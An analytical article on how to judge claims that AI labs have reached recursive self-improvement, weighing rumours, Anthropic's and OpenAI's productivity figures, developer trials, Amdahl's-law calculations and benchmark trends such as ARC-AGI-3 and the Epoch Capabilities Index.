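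A sincere claim can also be wrong. An employee may believe that RSI is close without having seen the measurements, perhaps because colleagues on another team believe it. Testimony is most useful when the speaker describes something they saw themselves, such as an agent choosing and completing an experiment that a person would previously have planned.

### How rumours travel

The best-known evidence that false stories spread further than true ones is *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018) by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. They studied stories that circulated on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 and that six fact-checking organisations had assessed. They analysed about 126,000 cascades, each made up of an original tweet and all the retweets that descended from it. About 3 million people tweeted the stories more than 4.5 million times.

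True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the largest 1% of retweet chains for false stories routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. People who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so large accounts did not explain the gap. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, even after allowing for such differences between accounts. Removing suspected bots did not change the main result. False stories were also more novel than true ones, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

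In *Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size* (2021), Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed data on how true and false stories spread. When they compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in depth, breadth and speed almost disappeared. False stories still produced larger cascades, but they did not otherwise seem to spread differently. The shape of a rumour's spread is therefore weak evidence of whether it is true.

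The original sample also consisted of stories that fact-checkers had chosen to examine. Vosoughi's team found similar results in a second set of about 13,000 cascades that students had checked, but neither set represents everything people share. X also selects posts for its users very differently from the Twitter of 2006. And although false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, that doesn't mean a popular post is 70% likely to be false. The safest lesson for rumours about AI labs is that popularity is no reason to believe them. "Google has built a self-improving AI" is novel and alarming whether or not it is true, so it is likely to spread further than "Google's agents tested some model variants overnight".

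Repetition can make a rumour seem better supported than it is. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil found that people were as confident in a conclusion when several reports relied on one primary source as when the reports had independent sources. This happened even right after participants had said that independent sources were more believable.

RSI claims circulate this way. When Amodei wrote that RSI was starting to happen "across the industry", he linked that phrase to an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's name to its own account. Both sources are informed, but in each a lab is describing itself. Neither link concerned Google, so the X user who saw the essay as confirmation of the DeepMind rumour was mistaken. By 30 November, when Freedom Bunker quoted a reaction that began "Google: potentially achieves RSI", the rumour was 80 days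 old and had become a premise in an argument about regulation.

People can also mistake a coincidence for confirmation. On the last weekend of November, industry insiders passed on a rumour that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm it, and some experts thought the claims overblown or mistaken. On the Monday, the company announced its training delay, which was partly meant to improve security. Anyone who had heard the rumour might easily take this as proof. Amodei said that no incident had triggered the decision. That is easy to say, but he also described moving dozens of technical staff to safety and security work over the preceding months, and Anthropic's employees could contradict him if his dates were wrong. If the dates are right, much of the preparation came before the rumour.

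## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Labs also publish figures on how AI affects their research. Figures are easier to judge than statements because readers can ask what the lab counted and left out. The table's last column gives the strongest of the five versions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) that each figure could support if it were perfectly accurate.

| Figure | Result | Strongest version it can support |
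|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Assistance |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Assistance |
| Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity | Median of about 4x in March 2026, average of about 12x in October | Assistance |
| Share of Anthropic's AI R&D that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Delegation |
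| Claude's speedup of a small training program | About 3x in May 2025, about 52x in April 2026 | Delegation |
| OpenAI's "research intern" | Clearly specified tasks, some worth several days of a researcher's time | Delegation |
| Anthropic's estimates of its overall pace | At least 1.5x, then about 1.7x, the earlier rate | Measured acceleration |

### How the labs made their figures

Anthropic calculated the code share by counting the lines merged into its production code that it could trace to Claude. People typed less than the remaining 20%, because the tracing is incomplete and some of those lines come from software that generates files automatically. The figure is probably sound, but it measures only who wrote the lines, not who decided what they should do.

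Output per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started running code itself, and climbed faster in 2026. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Staff also use Claude for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody would otherwise have made them.

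The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

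According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic drew on internal work records, including Slack messages. The company acknowledges that its own models did the rating. If it used the same method in both months, rating errors would distort the change between them less than the level in either one. But a scale with discrete levels can exaggerate a change. If a quarter of the work had been just short of AL4 in February, one slightly better model could have raised all of it to AL4. The index also doesn't account for time, and checking an experiment that Claude led may take a researcher as long as running it.

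For the training task, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. A run that took 100 minutes would take about 33 at a 3-fold speedup and just under 2 at a 52-fold speedup. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the 52-fold result is not a reason to expect the same speedup in real training. The comparison between models is more useful because the task stayed the same. It shows a large gain in ability on work that has a fixed goal and an automatic check.

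Anthropic also tested research judgement, where people still have the advantage. It selected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It preferred the model's choice in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and in 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

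The researchers had made a poor choice in all 129 cases, so their choices were easy to improve on. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice was already good, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If a quarter of all decisions were of the first kind and the rest were of the second, a model with these scores would beat the researcher in about 31% of decisions. The test supports delegating some choices to Claude, particularly when a researcher is stuck, but it is far from showing that Claude could direct the research.

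When OpenAI announced its "research intern", it disclosed that people had stepped in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. That figure excludes failed tasks, so it leaves out the time lost on them. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the share of coding sessions in which Claude clearly finished the job without corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, that share reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a Claude model judged the sessions, and people may have changed what they asked for over that period.

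In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Flat results are evidence against the idea that each new model does noticeably more of the research than the last, but new models could still save a lot of time on tasks that earlier models could already do.

### What the staff polls measured

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question sensibly covered only projects that respondents would have worked on anyway, which excluded extras like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

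The 12x figure has a weaker basis. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the figure came from informal Slack polls and interviews in which employees compared working with Anthropic's most capable internal model to working without AI. It was double what employees had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the result as "up to" 12 times. METR considered the answers very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

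The result also depends on whether the average is a mean or a median. If five people answer 2, 3, 4, 6 and 45, the median is 4 but the mean is 12. Anthropic's earlier survey of heavy users of Opus 4.5 had a median of 2 and a mean above 3. If the October figure is a mean, part of the rise from 4 to 12 comes from switching to a different statistic.

Even an accurate poll would measure uplift. Getting from there to the pace of research takes a further calculation.

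### Why a large gain on one step can be a small gain overall

Amdahl's law has a simple formula. Let p be the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s the speedup on that share. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so the overall speedup is:

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes half of a 100-hour project 12 times faster, those 50 hours shrink to about 4 and the other 50 stay the same. The project then takes about 54 hours, an overall speedup of about 1.85 times. If AI makes 80% of the work 12 times faster, the project takes about 27 hours, a speedup of 3.75 times.

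| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 4 times faster | 12 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6x | 1.85x | 2x |
| 80% | 2.5x | 3.75x | 5x |
| 95% | 3.5x | 7.7x | 20x |

When AI helps with only half the work, increasing the speedup on that half from 4-fold to 12-fold raises the overall speed by 15%. Extending the 12-fold speedup from half the work to 80% of it doubles the overall speed. A claim that staff are "12 times faster" is therefore hard to assess without knowing how much of their work it covers.

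Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a real example. Its Gemini models propose changes to programs, and automatic tests select the best ones. DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%. By the formula, that kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time, so making it infinitely fast would have saved only that 5%. Here AI sped up the training of its own successors, and a leaker could accurately have posted that an AI had made Gemini's training code 23% faster, but most readers would have imagined a much larger effect than a 1% cut in training time.

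The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, which staff at Anthropic evidently did not. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and could now write it eight times faster. If their mix of work stayed the same, their output of everything, including code, would rise about 1.8 times, and even instant coding would only double it. But code per engineer rose eightfold, so either the staff moved towards projects that need more code, or they now use more lines for the same purpose.

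### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how the eightfold increase in code output affects a researcher's total output. He assumes that researchers put their time where it is most valuable and that each additional piece of code is worth less than the one before. In the simplest version of his model, the uplift in total output equals M^β, where M is the growth in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

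This result hardly depends on how well code can replace other research work, such as thinking and writing. If code is a poor substitute, coding must have become perhaps 23 times faster for people to produce eight times as much code. They would then spend only 17% of their time coding, which would leave much more time for everything else, and the uplift would be 2.75. If code is a good substitute, people would spend 83% of their time coding, so coding need only be about five times faster, and the uplift would be 2.91. Kwa points out that this stability is a mathematical coincidence, which occurs because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4).

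The estimate is much more sensitive to β. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he considers it very uncertain. A share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before they had AI.

If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial of AI tools, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Adjusting for the middle of that range reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to roughly 2.

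Some code has little value. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. People may also write more code simply because it has become fun. Kwa's model would treat such work as valuable, because it assumes that people spend their time wisely.

Given these problems, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, less than a third of the headline figure of eight. He stresses that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree, but it is still the most careful public attempt to estimate research output from lines of code.

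To account for compute, Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of R&D equals the labour speedup raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in compute raised to the power 0.45. With compute held constant, a labour speedup of 2.5 times makes research about 1.7 times faster. Even if every answer in the October poll had been exactly right, the resulting labour speedup of 12 times would have made research about 3.9 times faster.

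### Anthropic's estimates of its overall pace

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, put AI's speedup of the company's research as a whole "well short of" a sustained doubling, with gains concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. This is hard to reconcile with the March poll about the same model, because by Greenblatt's rule the poll's uplift of 4 would speed up research 2.1 times. The employees probably overestimated their gains, as Anthropic suspected, though the rule could also give labour too much weight.

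Anthropic stated in its public August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that METR had read. Its central estimate was only just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

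The public sentence was defensible because 1.97 is less than 2, but it would also have been true if the speedup were 1.3. Anthropic had some reason for caution, since it thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

The next estimate came from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, which gave a speedup of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of about 1.7. METR's figure in November was higher because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae. A lab that calculates its pace only from released models can therefore miss an acceleration that has already begun.

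These estimates are the only company figures in the table that bear directly on measured acceleration, but they leave the cause open.

### Trials with developers

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems because it compares similar tasks with and without AI. The best-known one is now mainly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

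This trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, and it is often cited as a reason to dismiss all self-reported productivity. But the developers' estimates were too high by a factor of only about 1.5, and the same correction would reduce a reported 12x speedup to 8x. An error of this kind can't account for the October polls on its own unless it grows with the size of the effect. Many of the developers also had little experience with AI tools, unlike Anthropic's staff.

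METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. The 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks. In an update the following February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

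METR considered even these results unreliable, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed withheld certain tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred more people.

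Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to eight of them but cuts the other two to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 82. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, it will show no time saved.

Developers who ran several agents at once also could not easily say how long each task had taken, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that its estimates of the speedup were likely too low. But it called the data "only very weak evidence" of how much AI's effect had changed since the first trial.

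METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, or assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The second option would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Frontier labs would face the same problem if they compared work with and without AI, since a researcher who relies on 30 agents is unlikely to give them up for a month. A randomised comparison of a new model with the previous one would be easier to run.

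A successful trial of this kind would show how much AI assistance speeds up typical tasks, but not whether the extra work this allows leads to better models.

### More code and finished research

*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan, covers research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on software development. They found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

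An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as much activity, which would produce about 1.7 times as much output in Kwa's model with β = 0.5. Releases rose to only 1.3 times their earlier level. The comparison is rough, because 180% is the top of the range and a software release is not a research result, but it suggests that coding gains can increase the output of finished products even less than his model predicts. The downloads are harder to interpret, since users have limited time and may not install more software just because developers publish more.

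Kirgis and colleagues tested delegation more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The team repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

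Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be hard on work that approaches their own question differently. But the result fits well with what Anthropic reports about Claude's strengths. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, the agents had a score to improve and did much better than people. In the NeurIPS projects, they also had to produce research that an expert would accept as good. The study is good evidence that people could delegate the engineering by mid-2026, and some evidence that agents could not yet do research on their own. Several stronger models have come out since.

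### METR's criticism of a staff survey

Surveys can also make AI look less capable than it is. In early 2026 Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The company relied mainly on their answers to argue that the model could not automate R&D and that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low. This question measures autonomy more directly than the productivity polls do, because a replacement has to do the whole job.

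In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious problems with the survey. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was close to zero. Arguing that the risk is very low requires distinguishing between these two views.

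The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees could see from the title and first sentence that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought such phrases could encourage people to understate what the model could do.

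Five employees initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them individually and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But the procedure was one-sided, because Anthropic questioned only these five. One of them never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". Anthropic was expected to correct this in a revised report.

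METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option for probabilities below 1% or a blank space for entering any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to track measures that might reveal an acceleration earlier, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on different research inputs.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mainly because of evidence from outside the company. METR had run its own tests on the model, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research.

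## What public benchmarks can show about a capability jump

If a model is public, outsiders can check a claimed capability jump by running benchmarks, without access to the lab's records. But a difference between two models' scores is informative about the models only if little else differs between the tests. Both models should be tested on the same questions in the same harness (the software around a model in a test), with similar spending per task. The questions should be private, so that no model can have learned the answers in training. Someone other than the developer should run the test, and other benchmarks should also show a gain.

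### One model, two scores

The harness alone can change a score greatly. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions, where a model has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed, so it is not just the share of games solved.

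ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested Astra in two harnesses on games it does not publish, and released both sets of results on launch day. The table shows four of the six reasoning effort levels reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
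|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Adapter runs also cost less, so higher spending can't explain the gap.

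According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large rise. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had also compared scores from different harnesses.

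OpenAI reasonably objected to the Standard harness. In July it investigated Sol's low score and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out each game afresh at every turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

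Someone could therefore quote either 38.3% from OpenAI or 7.8% from ARC Prize for the same model, nearly a fivefold difference. The change of harness accounts for a factor of about 2.9. The remaining factor of 1.7 comes from the choice of games, since the official score is for the unpublished ones. Sol may have done better on the public games because they were easier or because it had met similar material in training, and the scores alone can't show which.

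ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses because they are useful for different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models. The Provider Adapter probably better reflects what a model can do inside the lab that built it, where researchers use their own tools, so it may be more relevant to a rumour about AI R&D. A comparison over time should use only one of them. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A leaked score can therefore look like a jump even if the lab has only put new software around an old model.

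### Mismatched tasks and moving scores

A smaller mismatch arose in November, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable.

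If Fable scored, say, 50% on its 113 tasks, a perfect score on the other nine would raise its average to 53.7%, which would not close a 5.5-point gap. The two models also ran at different effort settings, but Fable had the higher one. OpenAI's model would probably still lead without these differences, though it would be safer to wait for someone else to repeat the test.

Developers' own figures can also change after publication. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's September launch post and, according to TNW, found that five numbers had changed. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI explained that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise. Anyone who wants to check a claimed jump later should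 therefore save a dated copy of the published figures.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their most flattering results. To limit the bias in its index, the ECI, it also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report scores whether they are good or bad.

### How large Astra's jump was

Even a fair comparison needs care, because equal gains in ability do not produce equal gains in a score. In the formula from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

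1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so scores rise quickly around 50% and slowly near 0% and 100%.

On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. In percentage points, the step from Sol to Astra was more than seven times as large as the step from GPT-5.5 to Sol. Measured in odds, the two steps were about the same size, with a roughly 21-fold rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol and a 20-fold rise from Sol to Astra. The first step took eleven weeks and the second took eight. This calculation is rough because 0.4% is a rounded figure and the benchmark scores efficiency rather than plain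 success. It suggests that Astra's jump looked so large partly because a given change in odds moves the score most near the middle of the scale.

Other benchmarks support a more modest reading. Lee gives Astra 166 on the ECI in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In June, Claude Fable 5 held the record at about 162.5. A gain of 3.5 points in 86 days is consistent with a rate of 15 points a year. On the version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in use at the launch, Astra only equalled the model it replaced. ARC Prize nevertheless called Astra a "step-function change" in frontier capabilities. That may be true of the skill ARC Prize tests, which is learning an unfamiliar environment.

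Lee also splits the index by subject. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Software engineering is more relevant to automating AI R&D, so its score would lend less support than the headline score to a rumour that Astra had transformed OpenAI's research.

### How long a change of rate takes to appear

Showing that the rate of progress has changed takes a series of good scores, not just the two needed to show a jump. Individual benchmarks are poorly suited to this because they tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes. The ECI avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. Its scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 15 by another of Epoch's estimates. The table shows what would happen if a rate of 15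 points a year doubled.

| Time since the change | Gain at the old rate | Gain at double the rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.75 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 12 months | 15 | 30 | 15 |

After one quarter, the doubling has added 3.75 points. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting models from o1-mini in September 2024 to Fable 5 in June 2026. Eleven of the twelve gains from one record to the next were between 0.3 and 3.2 points, and the other was 6. An extra 3.75 points is therefore roughly one more good release, which could happen because a lab finished a model a few weeks early.

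The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about 3 points either side. If two such scores have independent errors, the uncertainty on the difference between them is about 4.5 points. That would hide a doubling in the rate of progress after three months, but not after a year. A 30% acceleration, the size Google's safety report suggested for Gemini, would add only 4.5 points in a year and could easily go unnoticed. Fitting a line through many models' scores reduces the error, but only after the models have come out.

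Public data have revealed one large change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, although the earliest scores are very uncertain. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, also sped up in October 2024, by 40%. Epoch noted that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. There was no sign that AI had taken over the research, even though progress on the ECI nearly doubled.

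*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the same method to detect a rapid acceleration caused by automated research. Its test assumes that the rate of progress changes on a single date. Epoch AI points out that a real acceleration might build up gradually. Automation would probably spread through a lab gradually too.

### The argument over Claude Mythos

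Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, became the main test of whether outsiders could spot an acceleration early. It came two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and was far above Anthropic's earlier trend on the company's version of the index. In the system card, Anthropic estimated the change by fitting two straight lines that met at a chosen model. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the lines met at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if they met at Opus 4.6. On the second estimate, the two months after Opus 4.6 brought as much progress as roughly 8.6 months at the old rate.

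That is the most dramatic reading of the data and the least secure, because a line that starts at Opus 4.6 depends on a single new model. If the bend is placed one release earlier, the result falls by more than half. Todd, using a later version of Anthropic's chart, estimated about six months of progress in two months. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the Mythos announcement, was back on the old trend.

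Sceptics had a chart by Ramez Naam, who converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale and put Mythos at around 161, close to the industry-wide trend. Todd at first treated this as a disagreement between two indexes that might weight mathematics and coding differently. A reader of his essay pointed out that Naam had used Anthropic's own data, so there was only one set of measurements.

The two charts are compatible because one compares Mythos with Anthropic's own trend and the other with the industry's. Anthropic had been slightly behind the leaders. In Epoch AI's figures, its Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 153.1. A company that catches up can rise well above its own trend without changing the industry's.

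Todd considered four explanations for Mythos:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up.
- Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of compute, which would bring progress forward without changing the long-term rate. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times as large.
- AI had learned general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that would let it handle ever longer tasks.
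- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress was three times as fast.

He found the first two the most plausible, but ruled none of them out. A reader disputed the third, arguing that a junior developer who can finish a several-week task is not automatically as good as a senior one at planning a several-year project. The compute explanation is also uncertain. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic had trained Mythos with around 10^27 calculations, which would be roughly normal for the largest models of the time but could still have been a big increase for Anthropic.

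The fourth explanation would amount to an RSI feedback loop, and Todd argued against it. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in a poll, but Greenblatt put the true gain in labour productivity at about 1.6 times. Todd calculated that, after allowing for compute, this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The staff also had to build Mythos using earlier, weaker models. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, though it kept the details secret.

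Todd also looked beyond benchmarks. Combined revenue at the leading labs, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company grew faster. The price of renting AI chips, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months. Better software would raise the price by making each chip more valuable, but a surge in demand for coding agents could have the same effect.

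His most useful suggestion was to check whether the next big releases were also above trend on the ECI, and they were not. The record went from 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in early March to 166 for Astra in early September, a rate of about 15 points a year. If the rate had doubled in March and stayed at that level, the record would have reached about 173. The start and end values come from different editions of the index, but a discrepancy of 7 points between editions would be surprisingly large. The public data are therefore good evidence against a sustained doubling of the rate across the industry over those six months.

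Public benchmark scores do less to rule out an acceleration at Anthropic. The company's Opus models gained about 14 points a year on Epoch's scale between Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 that November, and about 17.5 points a year between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 in July 2026. If that difference is real, progress sped up by nearly 30%, but over the eight months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 it amounts to less than 3 points, which is within the uncertainty of a single score.

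### The index after September

By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was tied with Fable 5.1 at 166, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra shared first place. Lee had earlier given Fable 5.1 a score of 164, a difference equal to about seven weeks of progress at the usual rate. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again.

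Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a larger revision on 4 November, when the index moved to a new statistical model with better estimates of uncertainty. By 17 November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top. Anyone who extends the trend to December should take every score from the same edition, because a change of method could look like a change in progress.

### What public data miss

A capability jump may barely change the score on a saturated test. Epoch AI gives an older ARC-AGI test a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. By Epoch's formula, a model whose capability rises from 145 to 149 should improve its score on that test from 48% to 68%. The same four-point gain from 162 to 166 should raise the score only from 97% to 98.7%, which is easy to mistake for noise. Such a test also cannot show that a new model is twice as far ahead as people expected.

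METR's time horizon measure reached a similar limit when people wanted to use it on Mythos. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. In May, METR put an early version of Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Todd had estimated a horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos from its index score, but the suite's longest task was 30 hours. METR also said its June figures, which covered GPT-5.6 Sol, were not robust.

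When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months and grow from 12 hours to 16 in less than two months. METR's tasks would therefore soon be too short to measure it, whether or not progress had sped up. Todd suggested watching the horizon at an 80% success rate instead, because it is much shorter and would stay measurable for longer. He expected Mythos's 80% horizon to be about six hours.

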